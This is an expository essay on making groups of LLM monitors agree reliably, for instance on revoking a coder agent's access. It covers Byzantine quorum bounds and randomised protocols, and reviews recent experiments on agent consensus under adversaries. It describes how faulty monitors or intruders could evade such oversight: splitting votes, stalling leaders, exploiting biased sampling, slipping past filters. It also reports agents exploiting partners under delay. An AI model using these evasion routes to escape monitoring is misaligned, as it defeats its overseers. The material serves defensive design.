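A group has n monitors, of which at most f are faulty. A monitor that collects votes can wait for only n − f of them, because the faulty monitors may never send theirs. But the f missing votes may all belong to slow but correct monitors, in which case f of the replies come from faulty monitors and only n − 2f from correct ones. The correct votes are sure to outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

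With seven monitors, of which up to two are faulty (n = 7, f = 2), a monitor waits for five votes, and at least three of them come from correct monitors. With six monitors it could wait for only four votes, and two false votes could tie with two correct ones.

The same inequality prevents two monitors from relying on entirely separate evidence. With seven monitors, any two sets of five (called quorums) share at least three members. At most two monitors are faulty, so at least one shared member is correct and told both monitors the same thing. With six monitors, two sets of four may share only two members, and both may be faulty.

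Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, proved that no protocol can manage with fewer monitors, even if it only has to finish with probability one. A vote among six monitors, two of which may be faulty, shows why. A and B vote to keep the coder's access, C and D vote to revoke it, and nothing arrives from E and F until the others have decided. There are three possible explanations:

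- E and F have crashed, and the other four are correct. Those four must decide without E and F, and must all decide the same thing.
- C and D are faulty, and E and F are slow but also voted to keep. Every correct monitor voted to keep, so A and B must decide to keep.
- A and B are faulty, and E and F are slow but voted to revoke. Every correct monitor voted to revoke, so C and D must decide to revoke.

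A, B, C and D receive the same messages in all three cases if the faulty pair follows the protocol in everything except its choice of vote. In the first case, A and B therefore decide to keep while C and D decide to revoke, although all four are correct. Coin flips don't help, because the same flips are equally likely in each case.

The bound applies to the current members, so excluding a correct monitor can violate it. Doudou and colleagues point out this problem in two early systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which excluded any process they suspected, even if it was only slow. If a group of seven monitors excludes two that are correct but slow, the remaining five can't tolerate two faulty members. Guerraoui, Komatovic and colleagues (2020) designed a broadcast protocol for groups whose members join and leave. Before each change, correct members exchange what they know about messages still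 in transit. The protocol doesn't need agreement on the exact membership, but more than two-thirds of the members must be correct at all times.

### Making a monitor tell everyone the same thing

If G tells some monitors "revoke" and others "keep", they will count different votes. Bracha's reliable broadcast, a protocol from the 1980s, prevents this without signatures. Each monitor only has to know who sent each message. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) gives a short version, which works as follows for seven monitors with at most two faulty:

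1. The sender sends its vote to every monitor.
2. A monitor that receives the vote from the sender sends everyone an "echo" of it. It echoes only one vote per sender.
3. A monitor that has five echoes of the same vote, or three "ready" messages for it, sends everyone a "ready" of its own.
4. A monitor that has five "ready" messages for a vote accepts it.

Suppose F and G are faulty, and G sends "revoke" to A and B but "keep" to C, D and E. F and G can echo both votes. "Revoke" then gets at most four echoes, so no correct monitor sends a "ready" for it. "Keep" can get five, and if the group accepts it, A and B accept it too, even though G sent them "revoke". However G divides its messages, the two votes can't both reach five echoes. That would take ten echoes, but the five correct monitors send one each and the two faulty ones send at most two each, so there are at most nine.

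The threshold of three "ready" messages ensures that if one correct monitor accepts a vote, all of them eventually do. If A accepts a vote, at least three of the five "ready" messages it received came from correct monitors, which sent them to everyone. Every correct monitor therefore eventually receives at least three, sends its own, and ends up with at least five.

A faulty sender can still prevent its vote from being accepted, for example by sending it to only one monitor. Because reliable broadcast allows this outcome, a deterministic protocol can implement reliable broadcast without contradicting the 1985 theorem. Broadcasting one vote among seven monitors takes up to 90 messages, which is no obstacle if the monitors' harnesses exchange the messages without calling a model.

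This is enough for some removals. Each monitor could revoke the coder's access once it has accepted "revoke" votes from three monitors. Two faulty monitors can't produce three votes, so at least one correct monitor must have supported the removal. If one correct monitor accepts three votes, every other correct monitor eventually will too. The rule works because "keep" never has to become final. The monitors need full consensus when they must settle on one of two outcomes, such as merging the second coder's change or the third coder's replacement for it.

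### Deciding with coin flips

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that consensus becomes possible if processes may flip coins. His protocol for Byzantine faults needs n > 5f, so seven monitors can tolerate only one faulty member. They repeat the following round:

1. Each monitor sends everyone its current vote and waits for votes from six monitors, including itself.
2. If at least five of those votes are the same, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends "no proposal". It then waits for six of these messages.
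3. If it has at least five proposals for the same value, it decides on that value. If it has two to four, it adopts the value as its vote for the next round. If it has fewer, it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

Two correct monitors can't propose different values in the same round. Each would need five matching votes, and any two sets of five out of seven monitors share at least three members. At most one of those is faulty, so at least two correct monitors would have had to vote for both values. If A decides on "revoke", at least four correct monitors proposed it. Every other correct monitor waits for six of the seven messages, so it receives at least three of those proposals and adopts "revoke". In the next round, all six correct monitors vote "revoke" and decide on it. These guarantees don't depend on the coin flips or on how late messages arrive.

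Monitors need the coins when the votes are split. In any round, correct monitors can adopt at most one value, and the votes already cast determine which one before any monitor flips a coin. If all the coins match that value, all the correct monitors agree. With six correct monitors, the chance of this is at least 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance that it doesn't happen in 500 consecutive rounds is at most (63/64)⁵⁰⁰, about 0.04%, and approaches zero as the rounds continue. This doesn't contradict the 1985 theorem, because endless runs still exist but have probability zero.

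One chance in 64 per round is tolerable, but the chance shrinks quickly as the group grows. With 31 monitors, six of them faulty, the same argument guarantees only one chance in about 34 million (2²⁵). Ben-Or noted that the expected number of rounds can be exponential in n, though it stays constant if f grows no faster than √n. *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems* (Correia, Veronese and colleagues, 2010) reports that such protocols can finish in a few steps under realistic conditions. Real networks rarely deliver messages in the worst possible order, and participants often start with the same vote.

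Bracha and Toueg took the randomness from the network instead of from coin flips. They assumed that each message has some chance of being among the first n − f to arrive, independently for each recipient. They calculated that a decision takes 3.6 phases on average when there are no faults. For LLM monitors, most delay comes from the sender's thinking time, so a late vote is late for everyone and the independence assumption fails. This may help, because the proof relies on the chance that all monitors hear from the same set of monitors. But if an intruder can control delays, that chance is no longer guaranteed.

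### A coin that everyone shares

A common coin gives every monitor the same random result. That result has an even chance of matching the value that some monitors have adopted, so the expected number of rounds no longer grows with n. The monitors can build a common coin from threshold signatures. Each monitor signs the round number with its share of a key, and enough of these partial signatures combine into a single signature, from which software computes the result. *Steelhead* (De Angeli, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that its protocol needs from the coin: everyone gets the same result, both results are equally likely, and nobody can predict the result until n − f participants have contributed.

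A common coin can make a protocol worse. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) studies Ben-Or's simpler protocol for crashes, which works with separate coins whenever fewer than half the processes crash. If at least a third may crash, as with two of five monitors, replacing the separate coins with a common one can prevent a decision with probability at least one half. This requires an adversary that sees every result and controls message timing. It can wait for the coin to show "revoke" and then arrange deliveries so that other monitors adopt "keep". The common coin works if fewer than a third are faulty.

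Bracha combined randomised agreement with reliable broadcast, which prevents faulty monitors from sending different votes to different monitors. This reduced the number of monitors, n, needed to tolerate f faulty ones from n > 5f to n > 3f, the lowest possible requirement. Seven monitors can therefore tolerate two faulty members.

### HoneyBadgerBFT

Early randomised protocols were mostly of theoretical interest. Miller, Xia and colleagues, in *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols*, presented HoneyBadgerBFT as the first practical asynchronous protocol for keeping a shared log despite Byzantine faults. The log grows in batches. For seven monitors, a batch works like this:

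1. Each monitor chooses a random sample of the requests waiting at the front of its queue, encrypts it and sends it by reliable broadcast.
2. For each of the seven samples, the monitors run a yes-or-no agreement with a common coin on whether to include it. A monitor votes yes when the sample arrives. It votes no on the remaining samples only after five agreements have ended in yes.
3. The monitors jointly decrypt the included samples and add the requests to the log in a fixed order.

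The batch includes at least five samples, at least three of them from correct monitors. Encrypting the samples prevents censorship. If F and G could read them, they might try to exclude every sample that contained a request to revoke their access. Decryption requires shares from three monitors, and the correct ones release theirs only after the group has fixed the batch.

Miller and colleagues ran HoneyBadgerBFT on up to 104 machines across five continents, all behaving correctly. It processed more than 20,000 requests a second with up to 40 machines and more than 1,500 with 104, though a batch in the largest test took up to six minutes. They also ran it over Tor, an anonymity network with very uneven delays. In one test with eight participants, messages took 12 seconds on average, but one took 316 seconds. The protocol needed no adjustment because it has no timeouts to set.

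They also showed how a partially synchronous protocol can stall. In PBFT, a leader proposes each decision, and the other machines replace it if progress stops. In the test, one machine had crashed, and an attacker delayed messages whenever a working machine was leader and delivered them promptly only when the crashed machine was. The system kept requesting new leaders and never made progress. An intruder could try something similar against LLM monitors by flooding the leader's model provider with requests.

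### What asynchrony costs now

Doing without timing assumptions adds fewer rounds in newer protocols than it did in older ones. In several of the newer protocols, each message refers to messages from the previous round, and these references serve as votes. De Angeli and colleagues give three rounds for Mysticeti, a partially synchronous protocol of this type, and four or five for Mahi-Mahi, an asynchronous one. Both need n ≥ 3f + 1.

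*BlueBottle* (2025) offers an asynchronous version that also takes three rounds, and in tests it matched Mysticeti's speed. But it requires n ≥ 5f + 1, so a group needs eleven monitors rather than seven to tolerate two faults. *Dugong* (2026) compared several such protocols and measured a delay of about 255 milliseconds for partially synchronous protocols with two rounds. Their asynchronous counterparts took one round longer, and the common coin added no measurable delay.

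The extra rounds delay LLM monitors by a few seconds at most if, as in the earlier arrangement, harnesses exchange the messages and the model supplies only its initial vote.

*Steelhead* adjusts how much it depends on timing as network conditions change. An asynchronous rule with a common coin decides every k-th round, and a faster, partially synchronous rule decides the rest. The participants regularly replay their shared record to find which k would have been fastest. If the log stops growing, they set k to 1, which makes every round asynchronous. Because they all calculate k from the same record, they don't need to vote on when to switch. De Angeli and colleagues proved in Lean that the protocol is safe and live. In simulations, it matched the partially synchronous protocol on a healthy network and stayed close to the asynchronous one on a bad network.

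### Signatures and trusted hardware

Signatures help most when delays have a known bound. If G signs "revoke" for A and "keep" for C, a synchronous protocol can make A and C wait long enough to compare messages before they act. In an asynchronous system, they may discover the contradiction only after both have decided. The messages then prove that G is faulty but don't undo the decision. Doudou and colleagues therefore require n > 3f even with signed messages. Kamp and Nielsen's *Byzantine Agreement Decomposed* gives the corresponding limits for a shared log, where fewer than half the participants may be faulty under synchrony and fewer than a third under asynchrony.

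Hardware can prevent the contradiction. Correia and colleagues describe a small trusted component that numbers and certifies outgoing messages, much like the network cards mentioned earlier. If G sends "revoke" as message 8 and "keep" as message 9, C won't accept message 9 until it has message 8. G can still send false messages, but it has to send the same ones to everyone.

With such a component, reliable broadcast works no matter how many monitors are faulty. Kamp and Nielsen showed how to build an asynchronous shared log from reliable broadcast and a common coin if fewer than half the participants are faulty. A group of five monitors can therefore keep a consistent log when two of them are faulty. Without the component, the group would need seven monitors to tolerate two faulty ones.

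Voting on the second coder is more demanding than keeping a log. In the six-monitor example, A and B couldn't wait for E and F, whose votes would have shown which side was in the majority. This happened even though no monitor sent contradictory messages, and hardware in the monitors can't supply a vote that hasn't arrived. Correia and colleagues likewise note that one of these hardware-based designs can settle on a value that some member proposed, but can't guarantee that it will choose the correct members' value when they all agree.

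| Protection against Byzantine members | Shared log, synchronous | Shared log, asynchronous | Final vote that respects the correct members' unanimous choice, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Trusted hardware in each monitor | 2f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

The asynchronous columns assume a randomised protocol. An operator with trusted hardware and only five monitors can still use the one-sided rule. Under that rule, three "revoke" votes remove the coder, but no number of "keep" votes is final.

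Groups can also be smaller if most faults are crashes. Kamp and Nielsen give the condition n > 3b + 2c for b Byzantine members and c others that can fail only by crashing. A group needs ten monitors to tolerate three Byzantine members, but only eight if two of the three can fail only by crashing. This suits LLM monitors if stalled tools and provider outages are more common than intrusions.

### Agreement on a wrong verdict

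In all these results, a correct monitor is one that follows the protocol, even if it is wrong about the second coder. If all seven monitors misread the same log and vote to revoke, they will quickly and consistently decide to revoke. The protocol guarantees only that the monitors reach the same decision, and that this decision matches the correct monitors' vote when that vote is unanimous.

When the correct monitors disagree, even less is guaranteed. Suppose three of five think the coder is dangerous and two don't. A randomised protocol may decide by a coin flip, which carries no information about the coder. An operator who wants split votes to go to a person should make "refer to a human" the default unless enough monitors vote to revoke.

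The protocol may also require a monitor to replace its vote with the coin's result, even if that contradicts its judgement of the evidence. It is better for the harness to make the replacement, since a model might generate reasons to disregard the result. The harness can record the model's original judgement separately, so that later readers don't mistake the coin's result for it.

### Why model sampling is a poor coin

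LLM agents already sample their output at random, but this doesn't necessarily give them a fair coin. Nothing makes a model choose evenly between "revoke" and "keep", and the text of another agent's message can influence its choice.

A biased coin can greatly delay agreement in Ben-Or's protocol. Suppose one of seven monitors is faulty, four correct monitors hold "keep", and the other two hold "revoke". An attacker can use the faulty monitor and badly timed messages to make the four adopt "keep" again while the other two flip coins. If the coins are fair, both show "keep" one time in four, and the six correct monitors then agree. If the two monitors instead use a model that answers "revoke" 99% of the time, both get "keep" only once in 10,000 rounds on average. An attacker with access to the same model could discover this bias in advance by asking it the question repeatedly.

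Separate copies of a model may also produce the same output if they have the same prompt and random seed. This would break the protocol's assumption that flips are independent, and the shared output wouldn't serve as a common coin either, because it is predictable. The harness can easily avoid the problem by drawing a bit from the operating system's random number generator, or by taking part in a common-coin protocol, without involving the model.

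### Is an agent that misreads its prompt Byzantine?

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* proposes treating agents that misunderstand a prompt as Byzantine, and applies the theorem of Lamport and colleagues to conclude that consensus is impossible if too many agents misunderstand. The post gives the condition for consensus among n agents, f of them faulty, as n > 3f + 1, which is off by one. The correct condition is n > 3f, so four agents can tolerate one traitor. The post's next sentence correctly puts the limit at (n − 1)/3 faulty agents.

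The larger problem is that the theorem doesn't count a consistent misreading as a fault. Under the theorem, more than (n − 1)/3 traitors can prevent agreement if they behave in the worst possible way. A coder that misreads "an app to track recipes" as a shopping-list app will probably describe the same shopping-list app to everyone, which makes it a correct process with a mistaken input. If all seven agents misread the prompt in the same way, they can easily reach consensus and build the wrong app. The theorem also assumes unsigned messages in a synchronous system, so it isn't a general limit on software teams, which can sign their messages.

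Counting misjudgements as faults makes sense for a question with one right answer, such as whether version 7 contains a stolen password. Suppose at most two of seven monitors either misjudge the version or break the protocol. The other five all vote for the right answer, so the protocol must choose it, and the bound that ensured agreement also ensures a correct verdict. This doesn't extend to open design questions, where two careful agents may read an ambiguous prompt differently without either being wrong. The post acknowledges that voting is unlikely to achieve much when so many different programs are possible.

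Its practical advice is to use tests and formal verification to turn misreadings into crashes, which are easier to tolerate. That works if the harness rejects any output that fails a check and the agent then stops. An agent that misunderstands the app but passes every test is still a problem, and one that keeps retrying failed tests is slow rather than crashed. The post is right that better models can't change the bound, but they may misread prompts less often, which would make it easier to stay within it.

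### When the monitors fail together

The operator has to justify the assumed value of f. Correia and colleagues warn that there is no point in assuming a maximum number of faulty processes if a single cause can affect all the processes. Seven monitors that run the same model with the same prompt are an example. If a comment in the second coder's code persuades one monitor that a security review has already taken place, it may persuade all seven.

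Suppose each of the seven monitors misjudges 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong in about 0.4% of cases, and the guarantee of a true verdict fails only in those cases. Now suppose all seven are wrong together in 2% of cases, with their independent errors reduced so that each is still wrong 5% of the time. Three or more are then wrong in about 2.1% of cases, over five times as many. With 31 monitors and a limit of ten faulty ones, independent errors exceed the limit in fewer than one in a million cases, but all the monitors are still wrong together in 2% of cases. Adding copies of the same model is therefore a poor way to improve verdicts.

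The operator can look for shared errors by giving the monitors 1,000 past cases with known answers. If each monitor is wrong in 5% of cases and the errors are independent, three or more should be wrong together in about four of the 1,000 cases. Twenty such cases would be strong evidence of a common weakness. Correia and colleagues recommend diversity of design to make failures more independent. For LLM monitors, this could mean using models from different developers, and having some monitors run the code while others read it. Two models with different names may still have learned the same mistake from similar training data, so the operator should measure how often their errors overlap rather than assume the overlap is small.

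Diversity among the models doesn't protect the protocol if all the monitors use the same harness. Monitors that share an error of judgement agree on a wrong verdict, and an outage at a shared provider stops them from reaching any verdict. But an intruder who exploits one bug in a common harness could control how all seven monitors send and count votes, and so make them reach contradictory decisions. Where contradictory decisions would do serious harm, the operator needs independently written harnesses as well as different models.

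## Do groups of LLM agents reach the agreement that theory says is possible?

Consensus theorems guarantee agreement only if the participants follow a suitable protocol, which ordinary software can follow exactly. In many experiments on agreement among LLM agents, researchers gave the agents no protocol. They told the agents to agree, let them exchange messages and counted how often they succeeded. Almost all of these experiments ran in synchronous rounds, so the agents did not have to handle late or missing messages.

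### Choosing a number together

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus only if all honest agents finished with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

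Without adversaries, ordinary software could solve this in one round. Every agent receives the same list of starting numbers, so a rule such as "take the lowest" gives them all the same valid answer. The agents had no such rule, and their prompt told them to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree.

In 600 runs without an adversary, the agents reached valid consensus 41.6% of the time. Most of the other runs ended in a timeout.

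| Runs without adversaries | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Both models, 4 agents | 46.6% |
| Both models, 16 agents | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that adversaries may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there are none | 75.4% |

The warning about adversaries also roughly doubled the time to agreement. Berdoz and colleagues describe the other prompt as not mentioning adversaries, but the version they printed states that all agents are honest. The 16-point difference therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and the effect of the warning alone may be smaller. The warning prompt also contradicted itself, since one line required all agents to propose the same number and another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first of these lines could wait indefinitely for an adversary to agree.

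In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The adversaries could propose any number and argue for it, but they had to send everyone the same message. Even one adversary sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus. Most failures came from running out of time, and few from settling on an invalid number. With four adversaries, stopping took eight of twelve votes, so if no adversary voted to stop, one hesitant honest agent could keep the game going.

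Nine agents with one adversary are well within the bound n > 3f, but that doesn't guarantee that the number they agree on came from a correct agent. If all nine announce different numbers, whichever one a rule picks may be the adversary's. The classical guarantee is only that if all the correct agents start with the same value, they will agree on that value. Requiring the number to come from a correct agent is stricter, but this explains few of the failures because invalid results were rare.

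Each agent called its model twice per round, so a 16-agent run that timed out used 1,600 model calls without reaching a decision.

### Trimming extreme values

A program can limit adversaries' influence by removing the highest and lowest proposals before the model reads them. Suppose seven monitors are choosing how many minutes of silence to allow, and up to two are faulty. The proposals are 0, 20, 22, 25, 26, 30 and 50. The program drops the two lowest and the two highest, leaving 22, 25 and 26.

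Any number that survives the filter lies within the range of the honest monitors' proposals. If a surviving number came from a faulty monitor, at most one other monitor is faulty, so at least one of the two lower numbers that the filter dropped came from an honest monitor, as did at least one of the two higher ones.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested this filter in a similar number game. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and added adversaries that pushed for either high or low numbers. The classical condition allows up to seven adversaries in this setup, but the unfiltered agents often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten runs per setting, the unfiltered agents agreed nine times without adversaries and never with two. With the filter, they agreed in all ten runs with two adversaries. In the main experiment, with 30 runs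 per setting, the filter brought agreement to about 100%.

Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. With two adversaries and the standard sampling temperature, the unfiltered agents agreed in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the test, and extra rounds did not consistently improve agreement. The filter's advantage is too large and too regular to be this sort of noise.

An operator rarely knows the exact number of adversaries, so Anand and Pappas also tested the filter set for six adversaries when there were actually none, two or four. The agents agreed in every run, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively, without the filter. The filter helped even when all the agents were honest, because dropping six numbers from each end of a list of about 15 leaves at most three, and these are nearly the same for every agent. Most of the agreement therefore came from the filtering,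 before the model made its choice.

The test was easy for the filter in two ways. First, the adversaries didn't know about the filter and aimed for the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade it. Second, success required only that the honest agents finish with the same number, so a group that always chose 25 would have scored 100%. The filter also works only on values that can be put in order, such as waiting times, and not on a choice between "revoke" and "keep".

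Filtering can also prevent agreement if agents hear from only some of the others. Suppose one group of monitors proposes 10 minutes and another proposes 40, and each monitor hears from at most f members of the other group. Every monitor then discards all the other group's numbers as extreme, and the two groups never converge.

The condition that prevents this covers every way of setting aside f agents as possibly faulty and picking two separate camps from the rest. In each case, at least one camp must have a member that hears from at least f + 1 agents that are outside its camp and were not set aside. Anand and Pappas checked every division of one densely connected network and found that it met the condition for up to four adversaries. Within that limit, the agents usually agreed even without the filter, so the filter added little.

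### Voting by confidence

Agents answering a question can't trim extreme answers, but they can give more weight to more confident agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this, CP-WBFT. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence.

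The method can measure confidence in two ways. One asks the model for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct.

With six of seven agents labelled Byzantine (85.7%), the probe version reached the right answer on every maths question. This does not refute the bound n > 3f, which allows only two faulty agents out of seven, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models answering normally. In the version that asks for confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. Before exchanging messages, the agents in the fully connected network were right 70% of the time on maths. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time.

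Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions in each test because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones didn't, so the right answer tended to come from the model with more reason to be confident. The bound n > 3f has to hold whatever the faulty agents do, but CP-WBFT would select a wrong answer if the faulty agents all gave it with a confidence of 1.0.

The two results also concern different problems. An agent can solve a maths question alone, and if all the honest agents do so correctly, they agree without exchanging messages. In consensus, each participant starts with a value that the others can't work out for themselves.

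Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. Their adversary gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent scores the answers it receives:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
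2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each of theirs, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. Among the answers it scored below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it allows for.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the group repeats steps 2 to 4.

The table gives results for seven fully connected agents with F set to three. The first three rows each have one adversary, four stronger honest agents and two weaker ones. The last row has three adversaries and four honest agents. The percentages are averages over all seven agents, so if the adversaries are always wrong, a group can score at most 85.7% with one adversary and 57.1% with three.

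| Questions and strongest model | CP-WBFT, before and after | Scoring by the receiver, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Commonsense, GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

CP-WBFT collapsed because an honest agent that reports a confidence of 0.95 adopts the answer of a lying agent that reports 1.0. In a fully connected network, every agent receives the false report directly. On the commonsense questions, the same false report reduced accuracy less in a sparser network, to 37.1%. That test had only 30 questions, but CP-WBFT lost accuracy on every set of questions and in every network Lee and colleagues tried.

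The bottom row used the most recent model, GPT-5.6-sol. Its four agents answered every problem correctly before they exchanged messages. After six rounds with three adversaries, the majority of them were right on 93.3% of problems with receiver scoring and on 10% with CP-WBFT. Receiver scoring prevented most of the damage, but the agents would have done better by ignoring their messages. Exchanging answers helped weaker agents more. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, groups of small Qwen models improved from 55.7% to 62.1%.

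Lee and colleagues also give a condition on the network. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must have a member with F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Under this condition, information from at least one agent can reach all the others even if every agent ignores F neighbours. The condition doesn't guarantee that the information is correct. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. The method also needs many model calls (91 for seven agents over six rounds), and it doesn't guarantee that the agents finish with the same answer.

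A probe could avoid the problem of false confidence if a trusted harness ran all the models and read their activations itself. If each company ran its own probe, an adversary could report any result.

### Separate agents for answering and judging

In CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus, the same agents answer and judge. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, which separates the two roles. Worker agents answer a question in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators exchange scores by reliable broadcast, and software combines the scores to select the best answer. The system has no leader that could delay the decision, but it assumes a known bound on message delays.

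The software combines the scores using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average. On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71% right, compared with 64% for a vote that needs two-thirds support and 50% for a simple majority. But Jo and Park didn't run the voting systems. They assumed those systems would pick the answer about a third of the way or halfway down the ranking, which favours a system that picks the top one.

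Another test used one question, eight honest evaluators and up to seven dishonest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to an adversary's answer and zero to all others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the adversary's answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority.

An honest majority doesn't guarantee that the better answer wins if its members disagree widely. With a single score and an ordinary median, seven liars out of 15 evaluators could raise a bad answer's score to the highest that any honest evaluator gave it, and lower a good answer's score to the lowest that any honest evaluator gave it. The good answer would then win only if its lowest honest score were higher than the bad answer's highest. In Jo and Park's example, the honest evaluators gave one wrong answer between 49 and 100 points out of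 100, and it ranked above a correct one.

### When do two texts mean the same?

Monitors often have to agree on text, such as the reason for removing an agent. One monitor may write "the coder deleted a shared file" and another "the coder destroyed common work". A protocol that compares exact text treats these as different proposals, even if the monitors mean the same event. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes how messages between LLM agents drift in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step, so repeated discussion can make the problem worse.

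*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed to certify agreement on meaning. In each of 50 tasks, ten GPT-4o-mini agents, two of them adversarial, judged a claim about the climate. Each agent gave a verdict (supported, refuted or insufficient evidence) with its reasoning. Software converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. If at least five agents gave the same verdict and their vectors lay within about 37 degrees of a central vector, the group could certify the reasoning as well as the verdict. Otherwise it certified the verdict alone, or nothing.

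Checking the reasoning doesn't make the verdict safer. The protocol needs seven matching responses to guarantee that most honest agents share the verdict. If seven agents give the same verdict, at most three can give any other, and two liars can't produce a lead of four, so counting verdicts would have been enough. When Xu and colleagues required this level of certainty, both methods accepted the same tasks. Each accepted 72% of tasks when the adversaries wrote without seeing the other responses, and 64% when the adversaries read them first.

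Two adversaries could exploit a weakness in the original protocol. On one claim, five honest agents answered "insufficient evidence" and three answered "supported". The adversaries also answered "supported", which produced a tie, and the protocol's fixed tie-break rule favoured that answer. The group then certified the honest minority's verdict and reasoning. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

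Five out of ten is also too few for a quorum, because two groups of five may share no member. The protocol avoids contradictory decisions by assuming that all honest agents decide from the same set of responses. In an asynchronous system, agreeing on that set is itself a consensus problem, as in HoneyBadgerBFT.

Xu and colleagues then had adversaries keep the majority's verdict but alter the reasoning, for example by widening the period that a claim covered. They compared methods for detecting these responses, each set to reject 5% of honest ones. The vector method caught between 0% and 8% of 200 attacks, depending on the type. A much simpler method, which checked how much a response's words overlapped with those most other agents had used, caught 38% to 80%.

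The vector method failed because one honest response in ten lay more than 57 degrees from the centre, while typical attacks lay between 33 and 49 degrees away. Any limit loose enough to keep 90% of the honest responses would therefore also accept most attacks. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest responses about twentyfold, which made attacks easier to distinguish. Word overlap also gives exactly the same result on every computer, whereas vectors can differ slightly between machines. But it checks only whether agents use similar words, not whether they are right, and Xu and colleagues didn't test adversaries that knew about the method and copied the majority's vocabulary.

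### Experiments with delay

None of these agreement experiments delayed or reordered messages. Three other studies varied timing, but none tested consensus with adversaries.

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a continuous prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. Each agent could change its choice every second for a minute, and the change took effect after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents used GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials per delay. They cooperated most with no delay, least with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and somewhat more with delays of 15 or 20 seconds than with 5 or 10.

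The agents exploited the delay without being told to. One agent noticed that its partner hadn't retaliated, interpreted this as patience and chose to exploit the partner again. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to slower cycles of exploitation and retaliation. The game's length may also have contributed, since a 20-second delay leaves time for only about three exchanges in a minute. The system was slow but still synchronous, because the delay was fixed and the agents knew its length.

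*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asynchrony. In 200 tasks, a lead agent kept working while subagents ran in parallel, and a controller decided when each result reached the lead agent. Some results were out of date or duplicates, and some arrived after the lead agent had acted on an assumption. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, attempted every task three times with results arriving this way and three times with all the results delivered together at the end.

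All nine models did worse when results arrived one at a time. Average success fell from 29.7% to 26.0%, and individual models dropped by 1 to 6 points. In one run, the lead agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held a required set of plans, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent before it could deliver them.

Zeng and colleagues also scored how well the lead agent responded to each late result, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model averaged 45.1. Duplicate reports produced the lowest average, 8.6, though this includes runs in which the lead agent finished before the duplicate arrived. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores by only about three points. A harness could remove exact duplicates by numbering messages, so the model wouldn't have to recognise them. The experiment had a single lead agent and no adversary, so it doesn't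 test whether agents can agree.

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to coordinate instead of only prompting it. All agents in a swarm use the same trained policy, and each communicates only with its neighbours. The main experiments ran in synchronous rounds, and further tests added random delays, lost messages and agents that joined or left. In these tests, the swarms kept most of their performance but recovered more slowly from disruption. Zou and colleagues don't claim that this holds for every message order or for adversarial agents. Random delays are much milder than the worst-case timing in the 1985 proof.

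### How much the evidence supports

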